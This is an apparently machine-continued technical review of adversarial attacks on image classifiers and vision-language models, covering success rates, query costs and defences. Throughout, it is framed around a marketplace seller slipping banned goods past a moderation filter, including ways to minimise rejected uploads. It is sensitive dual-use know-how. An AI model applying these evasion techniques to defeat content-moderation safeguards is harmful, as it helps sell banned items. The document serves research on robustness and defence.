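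An attack succeeded if the service's top label was anything other than "cat". Goodman reports a success rate of over 90% across the four services with two queries per image, but gives it as almost 90% elsewhere in the paper.

Before any attack, Amazon labelled 99 of the cats correctly, Google and Clarifai 97 each, and Microsoft only 58. Someone who uploaded the untouched photographs to Microsoft would therefore have scored 42%. Let $c$ be the share of images that a service labels correctly before the attack and $e$ the share it gets wrong afterwards. If the images that were wrong at the start stay wrong, the attack's success on the others is

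$$s = \frac{e - (1 - c)}{c}.$$

With $e = 0.9$, this gives 90% for Amazon and 83% for Microsoft. The correction is small when the error rate is this high, but it would be much larger for a weaker attack. If the error rate on Microsoft were 50%, the attack would have fooled the service on only 14% of the cat images it had originally recognised.

Microsoft's service labelled 98 of 100 other animals correctly, so its poor results on cats are odd. It may have recognised the cats but ranked a broader label first.

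### Noise and rotation

The year before, *Cloud-based Image Classification Service Is Not Robust To Simple Transformations* (Goodman and Wei, 2019) tested the same four services on cat pictures altered without using any gradient. Goodman and Wei added random noise, set between 1% and 4% of the colour values to black or full intensity, rotated the picture by 45 to 180 degrees, or kept only one colour channel. The first two changes, both kinds of noise, succeeded about 100% of the time except on Amazon, which still labelled more than half of the altered images correctly. Goodman and Wei guess that Amazon cleans up uploads before classifying them.

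The researchers also blended each cat image with a busy background picture, like a double exposure. This fooled the services nearly every time when the cat made up 10% to 20% of the mixture, and the researchers report that a person could still recognise the cat at 20%.

These changes are clearly visible. If the noise settings are variances on a scale from 0 to 1, as is usual in the software used, even the weakest setting moves a typical colour value by 57 of the 255 steps. But a grainy or tilted photograph may be good enough for the marketplace seller's buyers. The result also makes the 90% for PGD less impressive, because noise did at least as well on three of the four services. On those three, the surrogate's gradient gave the attacker a cleaner picture but not a higher success rate.

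### Matching a service's labels

A commercial service has its own list of labels, much longer than ImageNet's fixed list, and usually returns several labels at once. In an example from Mao and colleagues, Amazon's AWS Rekognition labeled a photograph of a baseball "Sports" with 91.7% confidence, "Sphere" with 86.7% and "Baseball" with 78.9%. All three labels are correct, but under Goodman's rule, which uses only the top label, this result would count as an error even without an attack.

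Suppose that an attack changes the answer to "Sphere" 84%, "Sports" 61% and "Baseball" 32%. These three numbers are invented, but they show how much depends on the rule:

| Rule for a correct answer | Original answer | Answer after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| The top label is "baseball" | Wrong | Wrong |
| The top label is the same as before | Not applicable | Wrong |
| "Baseball" is among the top three | Correct | Correct |
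| "Baseball" is above 50% | Correct | Wrong |
| "Baseball" or "sports" is above 50% | Correct | Correct |

Mao and colleagues used the last kind of rule. For each of ten ImageNet classes, they reviewed the labels each service returned for the unaltered photographs and chose by hand which were acceptable. They ignored labels below a confidence threshold. The threshold was 50% for Google and AWS but 10% for Baidu and Aliyun, Alibaba's cloud service, because the two Chinese services returned many labels with low confidence. An attack counted as successful only if no acceptable label remained above the threshold.

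Accepting a broad label such as "sports" for a baseball lowers the measured error rate, as Mao and colleagues acknowledge. For the marketplace, whether an attack succeeds depends on what its filter does with the answer. If the filter blocks a listing whenever the score for "weapon" exceeds 50%, the fourth row of the table applies, and an answer of "metal" is a successful attack even though it is true.

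### An average over many attackers

Mao and colleagues tested 180 settings, combining nine attack algorithms with surrogates that differed in architecture, depth, training data and whether they started from public weights. For each setting, they altered the same 200 photographs, 20 from each class, and sent them to the four services. The perturbation limit was 0.1 of the pixel value range, or 25.5 of 255 steps, enough for a person to see faint noise.

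For each service, the first two columns of figures below are averages over the 162 settings with ResNet surrogates. The second column includes only cases in which the service returned the same wrong label as the surrogate. The last column comes from a separate test with random noise.

| Service | Any error | Surrogate's wrong label | Any error, random noise |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Google | 23.2% | 10.0% | 39.1% |
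| Baidu | 19.3% | 2.9% | 36.7% |
| AWS | 7.1% | 3.8% | 16.5% |
| Aliyun | 6.4% | 9.7% | 25.4% |

Aliyun's second figure can exceed its first because a service may return the right label and the wrong one together.

For the noise test, the researchers moved every colour value up or down by the full 0.1 at random, and drew again until the result fooled the surrogate or they had tried 1,000 times. On every service, this noise beat the average attack. Random noise did almost nothing in the coin-toss arithmetic, but that assumed a limit of 4/255, and this noise is more than six times as strong. Three algorithms that look for the smallest change that fools the surrogate also lowered the average, because they transferred poorly. The result supports the objection by Wang, Zheng and colleagues that large perturbations may simply damage the picture. Without a noise baseline, a study cannot show how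 much of its success comes from such damage.

Mao and colleagues compared six findings from laboratory tests with their own results. Only one held up fully: single-step attacks beat repeated ones, and untargeted algorithms beat targeted ones. Three failed:

- Simpler surrogates were not reliably better.
- No family of architectures stood out as a surrogate, although an earlier study had found that images made on VGG networks transferred far better than others.
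- Widening the gap between the surrogate's raw scores for its wrong label and the runner-up did not reliably help. A wider gap between the two probabilities did.

The other two held in part. The table shows low but clearly nonzero transfer rates for targeted images, which Liu and colleagues had concluded almost never transfer. Larger perturbations did help, but their L2 size mattered most. Its correlation with the error rate was more than 0.8, compared with at most 0.41 for the L∞ size.

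Starting the surrogate from public weights lowered the rate of errors of any kind by about two percentage points and raised the rate of matching wrong labels by about the same amount. Mao and colleagues take this as a sign that "similarity" between surrogate and target is not a single quantity.

### Why the two studies disagree

Both studies tested Google and Amazon, but Goodman reports about 90%, while Mao and colleagues report 23% and 7%. Part of the gap arises because Mao and colleagues averaged across settings, as if the attacker picked one at random, while Goodman used one attack and increased its strength. An attacker who chose settings well would do better than the average. Adding up the effects in Mao and colleagues' regression for VGG surrogates gives an error rate of about 45% on Google and 29% on Amazon for FGSM with a 16-layer VGG network. The Google rate is still half of Goodman's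 figure.

Perturbation size probably explains less, because Goodman's images were no more heavily altered than the most altered ones in Mao and colleagues' study. Goodman gives step sizes from 1 to 8 instead of a limit on the total change, and accepts any image with a signal-to-noise ratio above 20 decibels. At 20 decibels, the root-mean-square change is 25.5 intensity levels, the same as Mao and colleagues' limit.

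The studies also differed in their images and possibly in their rule for success. Goodman attacked a single class, using small pictures, and trained the surrogate on the same photographs that the attack then altered. Mao and colleagues used ten classes and larger pictures. Goodman also counted an answer of "kitten" or "animal" as a success if it came first, which Mao and colleagues may not have done. Neither study varied these choices one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown, though the baseball example shows that the rule alone could have a large effect.

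### Labelling services since 2025

Newer attacks have done much better than Mao and colleagues' averages, with smaller perturbations. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (Niu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tests an attack that averages gradients from points near the image and chooses each new point by following the previous gradient. Its targets were the general labelling services of four Chinese companies, which the paper calls "cloud functions" although they were not customers' code on a serverless platform. The table gives the share of images that each service still labelled correctly.

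| Service | Unaltered | Momentum attack from 2018 | New attack | Share of correct answers lost to the new attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Alibaba | 81.3% | 44.8% | 15.7% | At least 81% |
| Baidu | 48.5% | 29.7% | 10.9% | At least 78% |
| Tencent | 47.0% | 24.7% | 13.9% | At least 70% |
| Huawei | 64.3% | 25.0% | 21.7% | At least 66% |

The last column is calculated from the others. It is a minimum because an attack can also accidentally turn a wrong answer into a right one. It is fairer than the raw error rate, which would be 89% for Baidu, because Baidu's service mislabelled more than half of the unaltered images.

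Both studies tested Alibaba's service, which had an average error rate of 6.4% in the 2022 study and lost at least 81% of its correct answers in the 2025 study. Better attacks explain only part of this difference, because the momentum attack was already four years old when Mao and colleagues published, and it alone removed 45% of the correct answers in the newer test. Much of the difference must come from how the studies defined success, from reporting a chosen attack instead of an average, or from changes in the service.

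A second test from 2025 found similar rates, using only images that the services had first labelled correctly. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision Transformers via Forward Propagation Refinement* (2025) reports fooling Baidu on 86% of 50 such images and Aliyun on 80%. With so few images, the true rate for Baidu could be from about 74% to 93%. The test therefore can't show that the new attack is better than the rival attacks, which fooled Baidu on 76% and 78% of the images.

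*DP-TRAE* (2025) reports a 92% success rate on Baidu, also with 50 images, under a stricter requirement that all top three labels be wrong. Its method refines some images by querying the target, so this is not purely a transfer result, though many of the images succeeded before the queries had finished.

Targeted attacks sometimes work too. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) shows altered photographs that Google Cloud Vision labeled as the attacker intended, in one case as "American lobster" with a confidence of 0.89. These are a few selected examples, so they don't establish how often such attacks succeed.

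### Services built on vision-language models

A developer can now check photographs for banned goods with a vision-language model, which answers questions about an image in words, instead of a labelling service. Niu and colleagues also tried their images on five such models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Average accuracy fell from 79.2% to 47.5%, a 40% loss of correct answers, compared with a 74% loss on the labelling services. The 2018 momentum attack only lowered accuracy to 74.7%.

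The surrogates in that test were ordinary image classifiers. Attacks computed on encoders closer to those inside vision-language models work far better. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) used eight public encoders, most of them trained to match pictures with text. To decide where to concentrate the perturbation, they covered parts of each photograph with grey patches and noted how an open model's descriptions changed.

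The attack was targeted, so it succeeded only if the model described a different picture that the attackers had chosen. Across 100 pairs of pictures, with changes to the image limited to 16/255, it succeeded on 93% for GPT-5, 81% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 64% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, without querying these models beforehand. Two earlier attacks did about as well on GPT-5 and Gemini but succeeded on only 9% and 20% for Claude.

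Matching labels is also a problem here, because a free description doesn't use a fixed list of labels. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy scored how similar the model's description of the altered image was to its description of the chosen picture, and counted a score of 0.3 or more as a success. Human judges who did not know the scores agreed with the verdict 93.7% of the time. However, the descriptions often matched the chosen picture only loosely. GPT-5 mentioned at least one of three keywords for the chosen picture in 88% of cases, and all three in 19%.

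A second version of the attack, which also queries the target, shows how quickly the rates fall when the conditions tighten:

| Perturbation limit | Similarity required | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 16/255 | 0.3 | 97% | 85% | 70% |
| 16/255 | 0.7 | 45% | 40% | 11% |
| 8/255 | 0.3 | 82% | 46% | 5% or less |
| 4/255 | 0.3 | 26% | 11% | 1% |

The marketplace seller only needs the model to miss the banned item, not to describe a particular picture. That should be easier, but a description could mention both the attacker's picture and the item, so the seller's chance of success could still be lower than these figures.

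Other tests also suggest that success depends on the model. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) altered both a picture and its caption and asked whether the two matched. One established attack fooled the two small GPT-4.1 models 69% of the time, GPT-5 Mini 47% and GPT-5 Nano 33%. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026), whose targets include GPT-5.4, found direct transfer less effective on commercial models than on open ones, so it added several surrogates and random input transformations when testing the commercial models. The results of *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) are again hard to interpret because of how successes were counted. It asked two models for a one-word label and counted any change as a success, so a change from "cat" to "kitten" would count.

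The older rates are therefore a poor guide to current services. Mao and colleagues' averages for Baidu and Aliyun are far below the rates a well-chosen attack achieved on the same companies' services in 2025. Their figures for Google and AWS may be just as outdated, but the 2025 success rates given above cover only Chinese companies' labelling services, so they cannot confirm this. For vision-language models, a rate means little without the model's version, the perturbation limit and the rule for success.

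## How much can an attacker gain by querying the endpoint?

In a query attack, the marketplace seller uses the classifier's answer to each altered photograph to decide what to upload next, instead of uploading just once as in a transfer attack. Given enough queries, such attacks fool almost any undefended classifier in laboratory tests. In 2018 they took thousands or even millions of queries per image, but in some recent tests they took about twenty. This evidence comes from local models and commercial image services, not from cloud functions.

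Unlike substitute training, the attacks in this section work on one photograph at a time and start again with the next.

### Estimating a gradient from scores

Commercial image services often return confidence scores for their top few labels, as Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) note in *How stealthy is stealthy?*. An attacker could measure a gradient from these scores by raising one colour value slightly, seeing how the confidence changes, and repeating this for every other colour value. A single gradient for a 224 × 224 image would take more than 150,000 queries.

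Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, changed all the values at once instead, using a method called natural evolution strategies (NES). The attacker draws $n$ patterns of random noise $u_i$, sends the image once with each pattern added and once with it subtracted, and computes

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{2n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[P(x+\sigma u_i) - P(x-\sigma u_i)\big]\,u_i,$$

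where $P$ is the confidence in the label the attacker wants and $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise. Patterns that raise the confidence enter the sum with a plus sign and those that lower it with a minus sign, each in proportion to its effect. The attacker then takes a PGD step in the direction $\mathrm{sign}(\hat g)$ and repeats.

The estimate is poor, but it doesn't need to be good. In the linear example with weights of equal size $m$, one step based on $n$ pairs of queries raises the score by about

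$$0.8\,\varepsilon\, m \sqrt{n\,d},$$

as long as $n$ is much smaller than $d$. To lift a score from −1 to 0 under a limit of 0.05, or 12.75 of the 255 steps, the attacker needs about 4,200 pairs, which is 8,400 queries. Under a limit of 4/255, the same rise takes about 94,000 queries. The effect grows only with the square root of the number of queries, so a limit three times as strict costs about eleven times as much.

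Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues attacked a local copy of InceptionV3, an ImageNet classifier, with a limit of 0.05 and a randomly chosen target label for each image. They varied how much of the answer the attacker could see:

| What the attacker sees | Success | Median queries |
|---|---:|---:|
| All confidence values | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Top label and its confidence | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

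The last row is based on 100 images and the others on 1,000. Earlier attacks that estimated gradients needed millions of queries even with all the confidence values.

If the endpoint returns only the top label and its confidence, the attacker cannot at first see the target label's confidence. The attack therefore starts from a picture that already has the target label and changes it step by step to resemble the original photograph, while raising the target's confidence so that it stays on top. If the endpoint returns only labels, the attacker estimates a substitute score by sending many copies of the image with random noise added and counting how many receive the target label. An image near the edge of the target label's region loses that label under noise more often than one well inside it. Each score takes many queries and each gradient needs many scores, so the total runs into millions.

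The same paper reports the first targeted attack on Google Cloud Vision. The service returned at most ten labels per image, from an unpublished list of several thousand, with scores that did not add up to 1. An earlier version, *Query-Efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples (superceded)* (2017), includes an image to which the service assigned the attackers' chosen label, with a perturbation limit of 0.1. This proves that the attack was possible, but one image is not enough to estimate how often it would have worked.

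### Random search on scores

An attacker can also work without a gradient. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) changes a small square of the image at random and keeps the change if it helps. Attackers usually measure progress by the margin, the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other label. The attack has succeeded once the margin is below zero.

*Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis* (2022) describes the procedure. The attacker sets the side length of the square using a schedule that reduces it over time, picks a position and a colour change at random, and queries the altered image. If the margin has fallen, the altered image becomes the new starting point. The attack always uses the full perturbation limit, so under L∞ each changed value moves by either $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$.

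Changing pixels in squares works well against image classifiers because convolutional networks respond to patches of neighbouring pixels. In the linear example, switching the 400 values in a 20 × 20 square of one colour channel from $-4/255$ to $+4/255$ moves the score by 0.0125 if the 400 weights all have the same sign. If their signs are random, the score typically moves by 0.0006, because most of the effects cancel out. In a real network, neighbouring weights have the same sign often enough for large squares to make fast progress early on, and smaller squares then make finer adjustments.

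On ImageNet, Square Attack needed between a third and just over half as many queries as the best previous L∞ attack. In *Dashed Line Defense*, Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) ran Square Attack with 2,500 queries per image and a perturbation limit of 0.05, on 1,000 images that each classifier had labelled correctly. Accuracy fell to 1.6% for WideResNet-50 and 3.1% for RegNet-Y, both convolutional networks, and to 15.1% for MaxViT-T, which combines convolutions with a transformer.

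These tests pass pixel values straight to the model. Panebianco and colleagues saved their attack images as JPEGs afterwards, and only 15% of those from Square Attack remained nearly as effective. Compression would be a smaller obstacle for the marketplace seller, who uploads a JPEG with every query, because the answers would already reflect it and the search would discard changes that did not survive it.

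### Searching along the boundary with labels alone

A classifier's label changes only at the decision boundary, the border between images it labels one way and images it labels another. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) explains that the attacker must therefore search close to that border.

Boundary Attack, from 2018, starts from a picture that the filter permits, such as a harmless photograph. It then takes small random steps along the boundary between permitted and banned pictures, each combined with a step towards a photograph of the banned item, and keeps a step only if the filter still permits the result. The picture gradually comes to look like the banned item.

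HopSkipJump estimates which way the boundary faces instead of taking blind steps. The attacker finds a point on the boundary by repeatedly halving the distance between a permitted image and the banned one, then sends noisy copies of that point and averages the noise patterns, flipping the sign of those whose copies were banned. This is the NES idea with each score difference replaced by +1 or −1. The average points roughly straight into the permitted region, so the attacker moves that way and repeats the halving search toward the banned image.

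RayS drops the estimate and searches over directions in which every colour value moves by the same amount, up or down. For a direction $v$ made of +1s and −1s, the quantity to minimise is the distance to the boundary:

$$g(v) = \min\{\,r > 0 : f(x + r v) \neq y\,\}.$$

The attacker flips the signs in half of the image, keeps the flip if the distance gets shorter, then repeats this with quarters, eighths and so on.

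A linear classifier for four-pixel images shows how this method finds the gradient's signs from labels alone. Let the weights be 4, 3, −2 and −1, and suppose the score must rise by 1 to change the label. Moving all four pixels up by $r$ raises the score by $4r$, so the label changes at $r = 0.25$. If the attacker flips the first two signs, the score falls and the label never changes, so the attacker undoes the flip. Flipping the last two instead raises the score by $10r$, so the label changes at $r = 0.1$. The signs now match those of the weights, and no other choice of signs changes the label at a smaller $r$.

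Measuring each distance exactly takes about 20 queries per direction. A 2025 attack called ADBA avoids most of these queries by testing two candidate directions at the same distance and dropping whichever fails to change the label. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps this trick and adds a better start. RayS and ADBA begin by moving every value up, while the new attack begins with blocky noise whose mix of coarse and fine detail follows that of the photograph, because classifiers tend to be most sensitive to the frequencies that vary most in ordinary images. It then flips whole runs of neighbouring values that share a sign.

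The table gives success rates on a local ResNet-50 with a limit of 0.05, where any wrong label counts.

| Query limit per image | HopSkipJump | RayS | ADBA | New attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 | 6.0% | 16.5% | 22.5% | 55.0% |
| 100 | 15.0% | 25.0% | 49.5% | 66.0% |
| 500 | 20.5% | 70.5% | 87.5% | 92.0% |
| 1,000 | 20.5% | 89.5% | 93.5% | 97.5% |
| 5,000 | 21.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The figures for HopSkipJump may understate how well it performs. Liu and colleagues adjusted the number of noisy copies it sends at a time so that it could work with very few queries, and a small batch gives a rough estimate of the boundary's direction. The other columns show that much of the new attack's advantage comes when queries are few. RayS, published in 2020, already fooled the network on nine images in ten with 1,000 queries.

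Most of that advantage seems to come from the starting noise. The median distance to ResNet-50's boundary was 0.069 along the new attack's starting pattern, compared with 0.533 along RayS's. So for about half of the images, noise only slightly above the limit was enough to change the label before any search. Larger models took more queries to fool. On ViT-H-14, a large vision transformer trained to match pictures with text, the attack succeeded on 50% of images within 100 queries and 78.5% within 1,000.

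### Twenty queries on commercial services

Liu and colleagues also attacked four commercial labelling services with photographs from ImageNet. They compared the new attack only with ADBA, the strongest competing attack in their other tests, because the services charge for each request. The average query counts include only images on which the attack succeeded.

| Service | ADBA: success, average queries (limit 0.05) | New attack: success, average queries (limit 0.05) | New attack: success, average queries (limit 0.1) |
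|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Imagga | 83%, 105 | 100%, 20 | 100%, 16 |
| Google | 53%, 28 | 100%, 19 | 100%, 16 |
| Tencent | 33%, 26 | 75%, 20 | 97%, 16 |
| Baidu | 65%, 26 | 90%, 20 | 99%, 16 |

These are the highest rates that any study covered so far reports for Google's labelling service, and achieving them requires no surrogate. However, three gaps in the reporting make them hard to interpret.

The paper gives a sample size of 200 images for its experiments in general but no separate figure for the cloud services. The service rates are all whole percentages, which would fit either 100 images or rounding. With 100 images, the true rate for Tencent could be anywhere from about 66% to 83%.

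The paper also doesn't give the attack's query limit per image, which affects the average number of queries per success. If the limit was 100, three in four images on Tencent would succeed after 20 queries each and the fourth would fail after 100, so the attacker would need about 53 queries per success.

Most importantly, an attack counted as successful when the top label changed, and the paper mentions no exception for synonyms or broader terms, so a small shift in confidence that swapped one true label for another would apparently count. Under Mao and colleagues' stricter rule, the average success rate for Google was 23%. The seller would get past the marketplace filter only if the label it checks for disappeared, so the 100% for Google is best read as an upper limit on the seller's chances.

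It is also unclear how much the queries themselves contributed. The attack uses about its first 15 queries to compare starting patterns that differ in block size. At a limit of 0.1, successful attacks took 16 queries on average, so most needed almost no search after that. Mao and colleagues found that unstructured noise of the same strength fooled Google on 39.1% of images under their stricter rule. Separating the effect of searching from that of blocky noise would require sending each service one starting pattern per image with no search, and the published service results include no such test.

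### What the queries cost

Assume, as round figures, that an endpoint charges $1 per 1,000 requests and takes between 0.5 and 2 seconds to answer. An attacker who sends one query at a time then faces these costs per image:

| Queries | Example | Price | Time |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 20 | The new label-only attack on a commercial service | $0.02 | 10–40 seconds |
| 1,000 | Label-only attacks on ResNet-50 | $1 | 8–33 minutes |
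| 2,500 | Square Attack on WideResNet-50 | $2.50 | 21–83 minutes |
| 11,550 | Targeted NES attack with all scores | $11.55 | 1.6–6.4 hours |
| 2.7 million | Targeted attack with labels only, 2018 | $2,700 | 16–63 days |

In 2018, price was an obstacle to attacks that needed many queries. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues cite Clarifai's rate for detecting explicit images, at least $2.40 per 1,000 requests after the first 2,500, which made a million queries cost about $2,400. Price is no longer an obstacle for attacks that need only hundreds of queries. How long an attack takes also depends on the method. The noisy copies in one NES step don't depend on each other, so an attacker can send them all at once. In a random search, each query builds on the previous answer, so the attacker mostly has to send queries one at a time.

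The marketplace seller may pay nothing per query, since uploading a listing is usually free. The seller is more likely to be limited by the number of accounts available. Every upload the filter rejects leaves a record of an attempt to sell a banned item, and enough of them will get the account closed, whereas an accepted upload looks like ordinary business. Debenedetti and colleagues argued in 2023 that researchers should therefore count an attack's rejected queries separately.

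Counting rejections as well as queries can reverse the ranking of two attacks. Suppose a query costs a tenth of a cent, the marketplace closes an account after ten rejections, and a new account costs $5. Each rejection then costs the seller 50 cents. Locating the boundary to within one part in a thousand by repeated halving takes about ten queries, of which the filter rejects roughly five, for a total of $2.51. The seller could instead start from the permitted side and move towards the banned image in small steps until the first rejection. That takes up to 1,000 queries but only one rejection, and costs at most $1.50. The second method is therefore cheaper, even though it can take a hundred times as many queries, unless the endpoint also checks its request history for repeated queries.

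Score-based attacks do badly by this measure. They start from the banned photograph, so the filter rejects every upload until the attack succeeds. Even an attack with 20 queries would use up two accounts, and one with 2,500 queries would use up 250.

### Hiding, rounding or distorting the scores

A developer can make queries less informative by returning less. In the 2018 results for targeted attacks, hiding every confidence value raised the median number of queries from 11,550 to 2.7 million, a factor of more than 200. Hiding the scores mostly no longer protects against attackers who will accept any wrong label. Square Attack, which uses scores, fooled WideResNet-50 on 98% of images within 2,500 queries. RayS fooled ResNet-50 on 97.5% with labels alone and 3,000 queries. The comparison is rough because the networks differ, but hiding the scores clearly no longer makes an attack impractical.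 It may still help more against targeted attacks, though not for the marketplace's two-label filter.

Rounding the scores is a milder form of hiding them. In the linear example with a score of −1, a typical NES probe with noise of 0.01 changes the confidence by less than 0.001. If the endpoint rounds to whole percentages, the attacker will usually see no change. Stronger noise would produce visible changes but give a coarser estimate of the gradient. Returning only the label is in effect the most extreme rounding, so rounding cannot protect a classifier better than hiding the scores does.

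Distortion keeps the scores but makes them misleading. An earlier defence called Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA) divides the margin into intervals and, in its linear version, reverses the order inside each one. With intervals of length 6, a change that lowers the real margin from 5 to 4 appears to raise it from 1 to 2, so the attacker discards it. AAA never changes the predicted label, so honest users get the same answers. But Fu and colleagues found that an attacker can get past AAA by switching, whenever the search gets stuck, to changes that raise the reported margin.

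Their own Dashed Line Defense is meant to mislead searches in both directions. It cuts each interval into narrow strips and applies one of two formulas in alternation. For real margins $L$ between 0 and 6, with their settings, the reported margin is either $1.8 + 0.7L$ or $1.8 - 0.3L$:

| Real margin | Reported margin |
|---:|---:|
| 3.9 | 4.53 |
| 3.8 | 0.66 |
| 3.7 | 4.39 |
| 3.5 | 0.75 |

An attacker who accepts only lower numbers moves from 3.9 to 3.8 and then stops, because the real improvements to 3.7 and 3.5 look like setbacks. The search restarts only if the attacker finds a rare large improvement or lands in the right strip by chance.

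Fu and colleagues tested the defences on a local WideResNet-50 with the same images, query budget and perturbation limit as before. The table gives the share of images that the network still labelled correctly.

| Version of Square Attack | No defence | AAA, linear | Dashed Line Defense |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard | 1.6% | 73.4% | 72.3% |
| Reverses direction when stuck | 5.9% | 22.2% | 71.9% |
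| Sometimes accepts a worse image, less often over time | 58.1% | 61.9% | 60.9% |

The attack in the last row, which Fu and colleagues treat as the worst case for their defence, leaves 58.1% of images correctly labelled even with no defence, so it is a weak attack on any model. Surviving it is little evidence that the defence would survive a strong adaptive attack. The formulas are another reason for doubt. Within an interval, one formula produces only numbers above 1.8 and the other only numbers below it, so no two real margins produce the same reported margin. An attacker who knew the settings could work out the real margin, so the protection depends on keeping the settings secret.

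Even perfectly distorted confidence scores would not stop attacks that use only labels. Fu and colleagues state that their defence has no effect on these attacks because it leaves every label unchanged. At most, such a defence can force an attacker to switch from scores to labels, and the attacker can then expect to need hundreds of queries on a standard network. The distortion also gives honest users confidence values that can be badly wrong.

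A developer can slow a label-only attack only by changing the labels, the model or the pace of replies. Fu and colleagues also tested a defence that adds random noise to each upload, which can change labels near the boundary. This defence lowered WideResNet-50's accuracy on unaltered images by 2.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Adversarial training helped considerably in Liu and colleagues' tests. With 1,000 queries and a limit of 0.05, their attack succeeded on 48.5% of images against an adversarially trained WideResNet-50, compared with 97.5% against the standard ResNet-50. The marketplace could also hold each decision for an hour. An attacker submitting one listing at a time would then need about six weeks for 1,000 dependent queries, but still less than a day for 20, and every honest seller would have to wait too.

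## What changes when the classifier runs in a cloud function?

The same model returns the same label for the same pixels on a laptop, a rented server or AWS Lambda, apart from tiny rounding differences between processors, so moving a classifier into a cloud function does not by itself make it easier or harder to fool. An adversarial image may still produce a different result there, because the function alters the upload before the model receives it and the developer may have shrunk the model to save memory and money. Automatic scaling also affects how fast an attacker can send queries and how much the owner pays for them.

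Preprocessing matters for every remote classifier, while packaging and scaling are more specific to cloud functions. Only one known study, by Pathade and colleagues, attacked classifiers in cloud functions. The other evidence in this section comes from local models, a test server, a model-hosting service and microcontrollers.

### How resizing weakens a query attack

Most studies of query attacks use a local model and add the perturbation after resizing, directly to the model's input. Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström (2022), in *Do Not Overestimate Black-box Attacks*, object that nobody outside a real service can do this, because an outsider can change only the original file.

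Researchers tested three score-based attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one from each class, with an L∞ limit of 0.05 and at most 1,000 queries per image. They ran each attack against a local model in the usual way and against a cloud service with the perturbation added before encoding and resizing. Square Attack succeeded less often against the service and needed more queries. Bandits, which improves on NES by reusing what it learned in earlier steps, also did much worse against the service. SimBA, a simple baseline, succeeded on only about 5% of images in either setting, so its success rate could not have fallen much.

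The service was apparently DeepAPI, an open-source test server that the researchers wrote. It offers three public models (VGG16, ResNet50 and InceptionV3) and can return scores or only labels. The paper does not describe it as a cloud function.

The comparison between local and cloud classifiers changes several things at once. JPEG encoding discards some of the perturbation, and a full-size photograph gives the attack more pixels to search. Bandits can also produce pixel values below 0 or above 255, which a local model accepts but an ordinary image file cannot store. A real attacker therefore could not have achieved part of its success on local models.

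Wu and colleagues blame resizing for the rest of Bandits' trouble. Bilinear interpolation, a common resizing method, computes each pixel of the small image as a weighted average of the four nearest pixels in the large one. If the image shrinks to less than half its width and height, these groups of four no longer touch, and the pixels between them have no effect. Suppose a row of eight pixels shrinks to two:

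$$z_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(x_2 + x_3), \qquad z_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(x_6 + x_7).$$

The attacker can change $x_1$, $x_4$, $x_5$ and $x_8$ at will without affecting the result. In general, if $M_{ji}$ is the weight of upload pixel $i$ in resized pixel $j$, the gradient of the confidence $P$ is

$$\frac{\partial P}{\partial x_i} = \sum_j M_{ji}\,\frac{\partial P}{\partial z_j},$$

which is zero for any pixel whose weights are all zero. Shrinking a 1,024 × 1,024 photograph to 224 × 224 uses only 448 of the 1,024 rows and 448 of the columns, so 81% of the pixels have no gradient at all.

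In the linear example from earlier, however, the averaging hurts the attacker more than the unused pixels do. NES adds independent noise to every pixel. Noise in an unused pixel never reaches the model, and under an L∞ limit it doesn't reduce how far the other pixels can move. Noise in the four pixels of a group partly cancels out, and if the four count equally, only half its strength reaches the model. The attacker then needs four times as many queries for the same rise in score, or about 34,000 instead of 8,400. Changes that move neighbouring pixels together don't cancel like this.

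### What an attacker gains by accounting for it

An attacker can also account for the resizing. Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022) tested label-only attacks on a local ResNet-18 behind various kinds of preprocessing in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*. The table gives the average L2 size of the change HopSkipJump needed to produce any wrong label, so a smaller number means a stronger attack.

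| Preprocessing | Attacker ignores it | Attacker accounts for it |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 3.6 | not applicable |
| Cropping from 256 to 224 pixels | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Resizing from 1,024 to 224, nearest pixel | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Resizing from 1,024 to 224, bilinear | 25.5 | 6.0 |
| Resizing from 1,024 to 224, bicubic | 20.6 | 4.5 |

Nearest-pixel resizing keeps only about one pixel in 21. An attacker who doesn't know which pixels survive spreads the change over every pixel, which multiplies its L2 size by the square root of 21, or about 4.6. Multiplying 3.6 by 4.6 gives almost exactly the 16.5 in the table, so the changes to discarded pixels seem to explain the whole loss.

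The sevenfold loss of effectiveness that Sitawarin and colleagues describe in the worst case overstates how much more visible the change is, because the L2 norm grows with the number of pixels. A norm of 25.5 on the large photograph is a typical change of 3.7 steps in pixel value, compared with 2.4 steps for a norm of 3.6 on the small one.

The attacker who accounts for resizing first shrinks the photograph to the model's input size, so that the service has nothing left to resize, and runs an ordinary attack on the small version. The attacker then looks for the smallest change to the full-size photograph that shrinks to the same result. If $x$ is the original photograph, $z$ its small version and $z'$ the adversarial small version, the answer is

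$$x' = x + M^{+}(z' - z),$$

where $M^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse of the resizing weights. With nearest-pixel resizing, this simply puts each change on the one pixel that survives.

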